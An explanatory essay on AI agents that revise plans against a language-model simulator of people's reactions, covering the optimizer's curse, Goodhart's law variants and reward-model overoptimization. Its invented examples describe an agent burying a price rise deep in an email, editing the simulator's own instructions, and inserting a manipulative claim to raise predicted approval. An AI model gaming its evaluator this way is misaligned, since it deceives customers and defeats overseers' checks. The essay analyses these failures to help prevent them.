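# Optimizing a plan against the agent's own simulator of reactions

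## How an agent revises a plan against predicted reactions

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending emails, editing files or placing orders. Most current agents run on a large language model, which learns from a large body of writing to produce text in response to text. Given a description of a customer and the wording of an announcement, the same model can write what that customer might reply. An agent can therefore test a plan on simulated people before trying it on real ones. If the simulated replies are unfavorable, the agent can revise the plan and test it again.

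The *reaction simulator*, or simulator, is the model that simulates people's reactions to a plan. It is often the agent's own language model with different instructions. The *predicted approval* is the score the simulator gives a plan for how favourably people will react. The *actual reaction* is how real people respond once the agent has carried out the plan. In the *revision loop*, the agent proposes a plan, predicts the reaction and changes the plan, repeating this until the plan meets a stopping rule such as "revise until no simulated customer objects".

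In an invented case, a company has to raise the price of a subscription from $12 to $15 a month, and it tells an agent to write the email informing customers. The agent can test its drafts on twenty simulated customers and is told to keep redrafting until none of them complains.

### Why an agent would simulate people

Real customers will not read forty drafts of an email, and the company cannot start again once they have read one, because they then know about the price rise. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which reports twelve industry studies run on simulated users, describes similar obstacles in product testing. Recruiting specialised participants is slow, and an untested change can damage relations with existing customers. One partner in the studies wanted to know how clients would react to several wordings of revised contract terms without trying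 them on live clients. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026), which presents a PayPal system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, points out that a company has to decide before it can see how people react, which would be the most useful evidence.

Some actions also can't be undone, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as a particular reason for agents to predict consequences before acting. It traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase", which can first predict the resulting page and revise its plan if that page shows an unintended charge.

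Prediction takes extra computation. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents check their actions against a prediction and revise any that the check blocked. These agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as agents without prediction on digital office-style tasks, and about 3.15 times as many on simulated household tasks. For a message to many thousands of customers, several hundred thousand extra tokens is a small expense.

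Zhu and colleagues treat their simulation results as hypotheses to test later on humans. An agent revising a plan may have no such later test, in which case it acts on the simulated result alone.

### The loop step by step

1. The agent drafts a plan. In the invented case this is a first version of the email.
2. The agent passes the plan to the simulator, with descriptions of the people it will affect.
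3. The simulator produces a predicted reaction for each person, as a reply in words, a score or both. The agent combines these into one figure, the predicted approval.
4. The agent checks the stopping rule. If the plan satisfies the rule, the agent carries it out and the loop ends.
5. Otherwise the agent changes the plan, or drafts another, and returns to step 2.

Working systems differ mostly in step 4. Zhao and colleagues tested two set-ups. In the stricter one, an action predicted to breach the safety rules goes back for revision, and the agent must submit the new version to the same check. In the looser one, the agent receives the prediction and may ignore it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool for designing behavioural experiments. A simulator, a critic and a refiner work on the design in turn until the human researcher is satisfied. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025)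 stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row bring no improvement.

The company's rule for its email sets no limit on rounds and does not require a human's approval. A draft can meet the rule by improving until the objections no longer apply or by changing until the simulator no longer produces them, and the rule does not distinguish between these cases.

### Choosing, revising, and doing both

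*AlphaApollo* (2025) sorts methods that spend extra computation on an answer into parallel, sequential and mixed ones, and revision loops divide the same way.

In the parallel form, usually called *best-of-n*, the agent writes *n* drafts independently and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for everyday messages, in which simulated audiences compare the candidates. The agent gets very little information from the simulator, because it writes each draft without knowing how the others scored and the simulator only picks the winner. Picking one draft out of sixteen conveys at most four bits (log₂ 16 = 4).

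In the sequential form, the agent keeps a single draft and rewrites it in response to the simulator's criticism. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had models revise college application essays this way in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. In this form, the planner learns from the simulator's comments. If three simulated customers reply that the opening line is cold, the planner writes a warmer one and has a record that these customers care about openings. After ten rounds, the record is a fairly detailed description of what the simulator responds well to. Real customers share only some of these preferences, and the planner can't tell from the comments which ones.

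Lee and colleagues try to pass as much information as possible through this channel. In their method, a model proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best version so far and returns a verdict with written reasons. Every later proposal draws on all the reasons collected up to then. They argue that a bare preference carries at most one bit per comparison, whereas a written reason can indicate a direction of improvement, somewhat as a gradient (the direction in which a function rises fastest) does in numerical optimization.

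In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, models wrote code for drawings of unicorns, robots and other subjects, and a judge model with a preferred style, such as minimalist or stained glass, compared the results and commented on them. The drawings visibly diverged, each towards its own judge's style. After five rounds they matched or beat drawings that a model had made directly from the judge's full criteria. Lee and colleagues attribute this to judging being easier than drawing, but it could also happen if the comments revealed preferences that the written criteria left out. The judge's taste was the goal in this experiment, whereas for an agent writing to customers, the simulator's taste is only a proxy for the goal.

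In the mixed form, the agent writes several drafts, keeps the best, and uses the comments to write several more. Petit and Pachot (2025), in *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling*, describe a tool that supports this process. It scores a message as a chosen demographic group would perceive it and suggests improvements, so a user can both compare versions and rewrite them.

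A scorer's preferences can influence the planner even without written comments. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, studied a procedure that shows a model only its earlier high-scoring drafts before it writes the next one, and returns the highest-scoring draft at the end. They treat the language model as a mixture of styles, some concise and some elaborate. Each draft shown shifts the mixture towards the style it came from, so showing only high-scoring drafts shifts it towards styles that score well. Under assumptions about the model's training data and the scorer, they proved that this can get close to the top score with fewer drafts than independent sampling needs. The proof treats a high score as the goal. If the scorer were faulty, the same mechanism would also concentrate the drafts on styles that the scorer overrates.

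### Predicted approval, actual value and error

Write *x* for a plan. Let *S*(*x*) be its predicted approval, and let *V*(*x*) be its actual value, meaning how favourable the actual reaction would be on the same scale. The error *E*(*x*) is the difference between them, so that

*S*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) + *E*(*x*).

A positive error means that the simulator rates the plan too highly. The equation is true by definition and assumes nothing about the simulator, so what matters is how *E* behaves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum in different notation, as a measure that equals a goal plus a discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to cases where the discrepancy depends on the goal. This may well apply to simulators, since a simulator can misjudge the same features that make people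 dislike a plan.

Predicted approval is a *proxy score*, a measurable score that stands in for what matters. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A *blind spot* is a set of plans that the simulator systematically rates better than real people would, so the average of *E* over the set is clearly above zero.

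In the price-rise case, let *S* be the share of simulated customers who do not complain, and *V* the share of real customers who would not have complained by the time the first higher bill arrives. The case and its figures are invented.

| Draft | Where the new price appears | *S* | *V* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First sentence | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 2 | First paragraph, after the reason for the rise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
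| 3 | Second paragraph, after thanks and a list of improvements | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 4 | Fourth paragraph, among notes on new features | 1.00 | 0.20 | +0.80 |

The agent can see only the *S* column. Each rewrite puts more pleasant material ahead of the price, and the simulator predicts fewer complaints each time. It predicts none for draft 4, so the agent sends that version. The simulator processes every line, so its simulated customers reach the price in the fourth paragraph, after the thanks and the new features have softened the news enough for them to accept it. Real customers skim the opening, mistake the email for a newsletter and close it. They learn the price from their bill, and more of them complain than would have complained about the blunt first draft. The agent moved the price down the page because doing so reduced the predicted complaints, not because anyone set out to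 hide it.

Research on reading supports the assumption that customers skim. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found in gaze and mouse data that people reading model-written responses paid more attention, on average, to the early part of the text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people comparing two responses often decided before they had finished reading, and that the words they skipped clustered near the end. Those people were reading in order to judge the text, so a customer who receives an unrequested email has less reason to keep reading than they did. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which people who opened a privacy policy mostly looked at headings and the first sentences of paragraphs.

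A language model does not ignore things in this way unless instructed to. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated clicks on an online advertising campaign for a jelly product in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*. Real viewers had clicked in about 0.4% of the campaign's 974,423 showings. The researchers warn that a simulator given only a description of the person can overestimate clicking, because the model may treat a click as a statement of preference when most people never look at the advert. They told the model in their prompt that most users ignore adverts and that it should not default to a positive response.

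### An inaccurate simulator and a searched one

Every simulator is inaccurate to some degree. When Khedar and colleagues compared simulated reactions with the public record of real product and policy changes, the simulations had predicted 67–90% of the concerns the public raised. If the company had written its email by hand and run it once through a simulator of that quality, it would have learned of some objections and missed others, but the email would not have been especially likely to offend in the ways the simulator misses. The company could also have estimated the simulator's likely error from past emails whose reception it knew.

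A revision loop repairs or discards drafts whose faults the simulator detects, and passes drafts whose faults it misses. This happens even if the agent doesn't know the simulator has a blind spot. The final draft is then unlike the ordinary drafts anyone would have used to test the simulator. In the table, the error on drafts 1 and 2 is never larger than 0.05, so the simulator would have done very well in a test on plainly written emails. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization, but stronger optimization can push into a region where the proxy behaves very differently.

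Good average accuracy is therefore limited reassurance. In Zhao and colleagues' prediction tests, models could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many of the risky actions, because most actions in the data were harmless. If a simulator mispredicts reactions to one ordinary draft in a hundred, its average accuracy barely changes, but the revision loop may repeatedly end on the drafts it gets wrong.

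A pessimistic simulator is no safer, because the harm comes from *E* varying between drafts. If the simulator lowers every draft's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and best-of-n selects the same draft. Under a rule such as "revise until nobody objects", pessimism makes matters worse, because the agent goes through more drafts before the objections stop.

An error in an agent's simulation can favour the wrong action in a single comparison, without any revision of a plan. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes an agent in a text-based household that stood at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. The model scored four possible actions from 1 to 9, first without simulating their outcomes. It gave 7.34 to taking the CD, which was correct, and 6.82 to going to the garbage can, where it already was. When it simulated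 the useless move, it described arriving and finding the CD, and the move's score rose to 7.47, above the correct action. With the true outcome, "Nothing happens", in place of the simulated one, the move scored 5.04.

Some developers avoid searching against such scores. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) uses simulated conversations to produce training examples. It does not directly optimize what the agent says for reaching its goal, to avoid the risk of *reward hacking*, in which the agent gets a high score without achieving the result the score was meant to measure.

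A company could measure whether a given loop has this problem if it can get real reactions to a few randomly chosen drafts and a few that the loop selected. It would compare the simulator's average error on the two groups. If the simulator is merely inaccurate, the averages should be about equal. If the loop is finding the simulator's errors, the simulator will overestimate reactions to the selected drafts by more.

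## Why picking the best predicted reaction picks the simulator's errors

Even if a simulator has no average bias across all the drafts an agent might write, it will tend to overrate the draft it scores highest out of ten. A draft can score highest because customers would like it or because the simulator overrated it, and most top scores reflect both. An agent that picks the highest score is therefore selecting for the simulator's errors as well as for quality.

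### The optimizer's curse

The effect first drew attention in auctions. In 1971 the petroleum engineers Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell argued that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns, year after year, on offshore drilling leases won at auction. The encyclopedia entry *Winner's Curse* explains why. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every bidder, but each company has only its own estimate, and the winner's is usually one of the highest. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the winner's is probably too high. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be well below the coins' value, and the winning bid above it. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, found that the curse gets worse with more uncertainty about the value and with more bidders.

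*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) treats best-of-n as an instance of the winner's curse. In an auction many bidders estimate one object, while in best-of-n one simulator estimates many drafts, but in both cases the highest of several noisy estimates wins. The simulator's noise corresponds to the bidders' uncertainty, and the number of drafts to the number of bidders.

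Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described the version that applies to a single decision maker. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

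The shortfall is largest when the options have equal true values. When the values differ, the best option is easier to identify and the shortfall shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, they gave a shortfall of 0.22, but their simulation contained a mistake, and the figure in their 2007 correction is 0.54.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Let *c* be the draft with the highest score and *b* the draft that is truly best. Then

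*S*(*c*) − *V*(*c*) ≥ *S*(*c*) − *V*(*b*) ≥ *S*(*b*) − *V*(*b*).

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *c*, and the second because *c* scored at least as high as *b*. The last expression is the simulator's error on *b*, which averages zero if the simulator is unbiased on each draft. The overestimate of the chosen draft therefore averages zero or more. Only errors that differ between drafts contribute to it, since a shared error leaves the ranking unchanged.

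### A model with numbers

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed. We can set both means to zero, so that an average draft has a value of 0. If the standard deviations are σv and σe, the score *S* = *V* + *E* has a variance of σv² + σe².

The agent sees *S* and needs to know *V*. For normal variables, the average of *V* among drafts with a given score is proportional to that score, so it equals β*S* for some number β. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, finds β by averaging the product *V*·*S* in two ways. Since *S* = *V* + *E*, the product equals *V*² + *V*·*E*. The second term averages zero because *V* and *E* are independent, so the product averages σv². But *V* also averages β*S* at each score, so the product averages β times the average of *S*², or β(σv² + σe²). Setting the two results equal, and writing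 𝔼 for an average, gives

𝔼[*V* | *S*] = *S* · σv² / (σv² + σe²).

The fraction is below one whenever the simulator makes errors, so a draft with an above-average score is worth less, on average, than its score. If errors vary as much as true values do, the fraction is one half. If the errors' standard deviation is three times that of the true values, the fraction is one tenth. The general pattern also holds for some distributions that aren't normal. Vaeth (2025) proved that a less precise signal pulls the best estimate closer to the average for any symmetric, single-peaked errors, as long as the true values have a symmetric, log-concave distribution, which has fairly thin tails.

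If σv = σe = 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of ten drafts has an expected score of about 2.18. Its expected true value is half of that, 1.09. For the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, the expected score is 3.55 and the expected true value is 1.77.

The forecast gets further from the true value as the search grows, but the true value rises too. The company should keep drafting as long as drafts take little effort, and should expect only half the value the simulator predicts. The optimizer's curse explains why the company would be disappointed, but it isn't enough to make extra drafts harmful.

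### When more search makes the result worse

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one draft in 1,000 falls in a blind spot. The simulator scores it at +10, but real customers would react badly and its true value is −2. The other 999 follow the normal model.

| Drafts | Expected score, no blind spot | Expected true value, no blind spot | Chance of meeting a blind-spot draft | Expected score, with blind spot | Expected true value, with blind spot |
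|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 8.01 | −0.42 |

A blind-spot draft wins whenever there is one among the candidates, because +10 is about seven standard deviations above the mean of the ordinary scores. With 1,000 drafts, the agent has a 36.8% chance of having no blind-spot drafts and picking an ordinary winner worth 2.29, and a 63.2% chance of picking a blind-spot draft worth −2. The expected true value is therefore 0.368 × 2.29 − 0.632 × 2 = −0.42. As the number of drafts grows, the predicted score keeps rising, but the expected true value peaks at about 1.43, near 70 drafts. Beyond roughly 750 drafts, the company would do better to send a draft picked at random.

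Ordinary testing would probably miss the blind spot. Over randomly chosen drafts, it lowers the correlation between predicted and true value only from 0.71 to 0.67 and adds about 0.01 to the simulator's average error. A tester who checked 100 random drafts against real reactions would have a 90% chance of including none from the blind spot.

The fall depends on three assumptions: the errors are rare, they are large, and they occur on bad plans. Results improve at first because the errors are rare, so a short search seldom finds a blind-spot draft. Such a draft wins because its error is large. If the simulator scored it at +2 instead of +10, it would almost never come first in a search long enough to find one, since the best of 1,000 ordinary drafts scores about 4.6.

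The link between errors and bad plans matters most. If the same error of +12 affected one draft in 1,000 at random, regardless of quality, the winner out of 1,000 would be worth about 1 on average. That is less than the 1.6 or so for the winner out of 100, but still better than an unselected draft. If errors are independent of true value, picking the highest score can't do worse on average than picking at random, because a higher true value can only improve a draft's chance of winning. The loop can do worse than a random draft only if the simulator tends to overrate drafts of low value. It overrated the fourth draft of the price-rise email in this way, because burying the price both raised the draft's score and angered customers.

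The company in that case also set a standard for the agent to meet and did not limit the number of drafts. In the model with the blind spot, suppose the agent writes independent drafts until one reaches a required score.

| Required score | Average number of drafts written | Chance that the accepted draft is a blind-spot draft | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 6% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 300 | 30% | 0.95 |
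| 5 | 831 | 83% | −1.21 |

Most drafts that reach 5 are blind-spot drafts, because ordinary drafts hardly ever score that high. Raising the standard from 3 to 5 therefore protects customers less than it seems to. "Revise until no simulated customer objects" may well have the same problem, if some customers would object to any honest announcement of a price rise.

The example puts all the harmful errors in one lump. The general theory is about tails, or how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has *light* tails, so an error of six standard deviations is far rarer than one of three. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary.

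Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results about accepting only outputs that reach a minimum score, assuming that errors are independent of true value. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of accepted outputs grows without bound as the minimum rises. If the errors have heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of true value, that average falls back to the average for unselected outputs, and raising the minimum only selects for larger errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly finds that normal errors produce only a weak effect, but errors with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's make score and goal negatively correlated among the highest scores.

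To see which kind of error real scoring models make, Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, models trained to score text as human raters would. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by a language model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. A separate search for texts with extremely high scores found only small gains, in texts that a language model would almost never write. These results are good evidence against very heavy tails in that model, but weaker evidence against blind spots, since a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a fault that affects one text in 100,000. Several of the reassuring results from Kwa and colleagues also assume that errors are independent of true value, which they think is probably not the case in practice.

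Proxy error therefore doesn't always lead to the same outcome. Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-n, under fairly broad conditions, the true value changes direction at most once as the number of drafts grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The lucky draft in the normal model and the buried price are both examples of Goodhart's law, but they need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can weaken its connection to the goal.

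*Regressional* Goodhart is the normal model above. Ten drafts of the price-rise email all state the price in the first sentence, and the simulator rates one of them slightly higher than customers would. That draft wins, partly on merit, and customers like it slightly less than predicted. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the scheme, objects that this form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is reasonable, because the law describes a measure that stops working, and here the score remains a usable guide to which email to send.

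In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the plan into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, one sentence of thanks before announcing a price rise may really reduce customer complaints. A simulator that learned this from ordinary emails may wrongly predict that four paragraphs of thanks will also reduce them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The simulator's rule may have been a simplification that was accurate enough over the usual range, as a straight line can fit a short piece of a curve. Or the situation itself may change at some point, for instance when customers mistake the email for a newsletter and stop reading.

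*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose emails that mention a dedicated support line draw few complaints because companies with good service tend to have both a support line and contented customers. If the agent adds a sentence about support, the simulated customers complain less, but real customers complain as much as before because the service hasn't improved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no more informative. In the most direct version, the agent changes the measurement itself. An agent with access to the simulator's instructions could describe the simulated customers as relaxed about money,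 and predicted complaints would fall without any change to the email.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goal. For example, the company might hire an outside agency to write the email and pay it according to predicted approval. The agency notices that simulated customers tend to go along with the line "Most customers have welcomed this change", so it adds that line to the email. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

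A revision loop always produces the regressional form, since no simulator is exact. It also produces the extremal form if it runs long enough, or changes drafts enough, to leave the range in which the simulator is reliable. The causal form is likely too. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting among existing cases from intervening to change them, and the agent intervenes when it adds the support line because the simulator responds to it. Best-of-n doesn't entirely avoid the causal form either, because the agent wrote all the candidates, so a mention of support in one of them isn't evidence of how good the company's service is.

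Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate the output on the scorer's mistakes, so this can happen without an adversarial planner. The planner becomes adversarial if it has some other aim and uses the simulator's weaknesses to serve it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies. They warned that their results might not hold once models became capable of them, and current models are far more capable than the ones they tested.

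### The argument, premise by premise

The case against an unrestricted revision loop needs four premises.

1. The simulator overrates some bad plans by enough to rank them above good ones.
2. The agent can arrive at some of those plans by revising.
3. The loop keeps the changes that raise predicted approval.
4. Nothing else in the process removes the bad plans.

If all four hold, an agent that revises for long enough will probably carry out a worse plan than one it discarded.

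The first premise requires the simulator to overrate some plans that people would dislike, by enough that they score above the best honest draft. Small errors spread evenly over good and bad plans produce only the disappointment of the normal model. There is no general proof that a given simulator makes the larger errors. There is reason to expect them, because simulators learn mostly from ordinary cases, and an unusual plan can have features that raise its score and annoy people for related reasons, as the buried price does.

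A good enough simulator can keep blind spots from affecting most choices if the amount of search stays fixed. Suppose better training makes blind-spot drafts ten times rarer, at one in 10,000. When the agent picks the draft with the highest predicted value out of 1,000, the expected true value rises from −0.42 to 1.88, which is most of the 2.29 it would get with no blind spots. But if the agent then uses the better simulator to search 10,000 drafts, the chance of meeting a blind-spot draft returns to 63%, and the expected true value drops to −0.26. The more drafts the agent searches, the better its simulator needs to be, so a simulator that is safe for choosing among ten drafts may be unsafe for choosing among thousands.

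This arithmetic also assumes that drafts are independent, so it understates the risk when a planner revises one draft repeatedly. A planner that rewrites in response to comments can move towards a blind spot step by step, with each step scoring slightly higher, even if it would almost never write such a draft from scratch. It may need only a small edit to get there, such as moving a price from the first paragraph to the fourth. Wahi describes a case in which one change to a system's written instructions raised its pass rate with a judge model from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make it more precise at identifying defects, which was its task.

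The easiest way to make the second premise false is to limit what the agent can change. If the company fixes the wording about the price and lets the agent choose only among three greetings, somebody can test all three versions on real people. An agent that can rewrite the whole email, choose the subject line and decide when to send it has too many possible plans for anyone to test, and the same will be true of most useful agents.

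The third premise holds by definition for best-of-n and any other loop that returns its highest-scoring draft. It is weaker where the agent may overrule the simulator, as in the looser set-up that Zhao and colleagues tested. The premise also leaves out the planner's own habits. The loop can only choose among drafts the planner writes, and a model trained to be candid with customers may seldom propose burying a price. This makes bad drafts rarer, much as a better simulator does, but the comments tend to make them more common because each one gives the planner a reason to try something it would not have proposed unprompted.

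A company has the most control over the fourth premise, and a safeguard doesn't have to be very good to help. A reviewer who rejects nine out of ten blind-spot drafts and lets ordinary drafts through makes blind spots effectively ten times rarer, so the best remaining draft out of 1,000 is again worth about 1.88. This works only if the reviewer recognizes what the simulator misses. A second copy of the same language model might approve the buried price for the same reason the simulator did.

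### Whether discounting the score would help

The formula in the normal model gives the expected true value for any score, so an agent could apply it before choosing. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The decision maker combines each estimate with a prior expectation about what such options are usually worth.

In the normal model, the correction halves every score. The forecast for the best of ten drafts drops from 2.18 to 1.09, which is right on average. This helps when the company must compare the draft with something the simulator didn't score, such as last year's email, whose real reception was worth 1.2. Correcting the forecast would change the company's choice from the new draft to the old email. But halving every score doesn't change the order of the drafts, so the agent picks the same one as before. A blind-spot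 draft goes from +10 to +5 and still comes first.

Discounting can change the ranking of drafts if the simulator is noisier on some than on others. In Neyman's example, half of a set of medical trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The right correction multiplies the first kind of result by one half and the second by one tenth, so a score of 2 from a precise trial becomes 1, while a score of 6 from a noisy one becomes 0.6. A simulator might likewise be fairly accurate on plain emails and erratic on humorous ones. An agent that knew this could discount the humorous drafts more heavily and would often choose a better email.

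If the agent doesn't know how noisy each score is, a very high score is a sign of noise. Neyman also worked out a case in which the amount of noise is unknown and varies widely. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, and declines as the score rises further. An agent ranking drafts by expected quality would therefore prefer a draft scoring 2.8 to one scoring 10.

A full Bayesian treatment would handle the one-in-1,000 example too. An agent that knew about the blind spot would recognize that a score of +10 almost never comes from an ordinary draft, and would value a draft with that score at −2. But the agent would have to know enough about the simulator's errors to do this, and Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian correction deals with it, and the extremal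 form as harder to anticipate. If none of the company's past emails buried a price rise, the agent could learn little from them about how badly the simulator misjudges one that does.

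## How the real result can rise and then fall as the search continues

In the invented example with one blind-spot draft in a thousand, the expected true value peaked near 70 drafts and then fell. The example's assumptions guaranteed that fall, so experiments are needed to find out whether the proxies developers actually use behave the same way. Most of the careful experiments have used reward models, which score text as human raters would. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and it learns to give that answer the higher score.

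### A model in place of people

Measuring the curve on real people would be expensive, because they would have to judge the winners out of 10 drafts, 100 drafts, 1,000 drafts and so on, often enough at each step to reveal small differences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They called it the "gold" model and defined its score as the true score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's labels. Then they selected answers by proxy score and checked the winners' gold scores.

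They searched using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model that writes the answers to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the average gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The experiments included a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, which was higher than the sponge's gold score.

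So the gold model is wrong about the riddle too. The experiment measures how far one model's preferences drift from another's under selection, and Gao and colleagues note that their set-up doesn't cover any gap between the gold labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the proxy and the gold model make the same error, neither score will show it, and the real decline would be worse than the measured one.

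### How far selection has moved the output

The number of drafts measures the amount of search in best-of-n, but reinforcement learning has no such number. Gao and colleagues measured search in both methods with KL divergence. Suppose a model writes a certain email once in 1,000 attempts, and the selection process delivers it once in 100. Selection makes that email 10 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over everything the selection process delivers, in units called nats.

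For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank every draft the model might write by proxy score, and let *u* be a draft's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An unselected draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* drafts falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(*n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹) for the winning draft, or log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. That last average is −1/*n*, which gives

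KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Choosing the better of two drafts moves the output by 0.19 nats, the best of 16 by about 1.8, and the best of 1,000 by 5.9. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many drafts.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the most selection can do is make it always give the better one. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model rarely repeats an output. If no email has a probability above one in a million, the paper's bound on the error at *n* = 16 is less than 0.001 nats.

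Ties have a similar effect. They matter for the price-rise email because the score is coarse: a panel of twenty simulated customers can produce only 21 different scores. Suppose one draft in fifty draws no simulated complaints, and the agent picks at random among such drafts. Best-of-n can then never move the output distribution by more than log 50, about 3.9 nats, however many drafts the agent writes. This limit doesn't help if most of the drafts with no simulated complaints are in the simulator's blind spot.

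### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and *R* for the gain in gold score over an unselected answer. Two formulas fitted their measurements well:

- best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both formulas, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first and β how strongly the curve bends down, and both values depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, about 10 nats. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The second formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so they doubt that it holds for very small amounts of training.

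The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log *d* = α/β − 1 and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its own peak.

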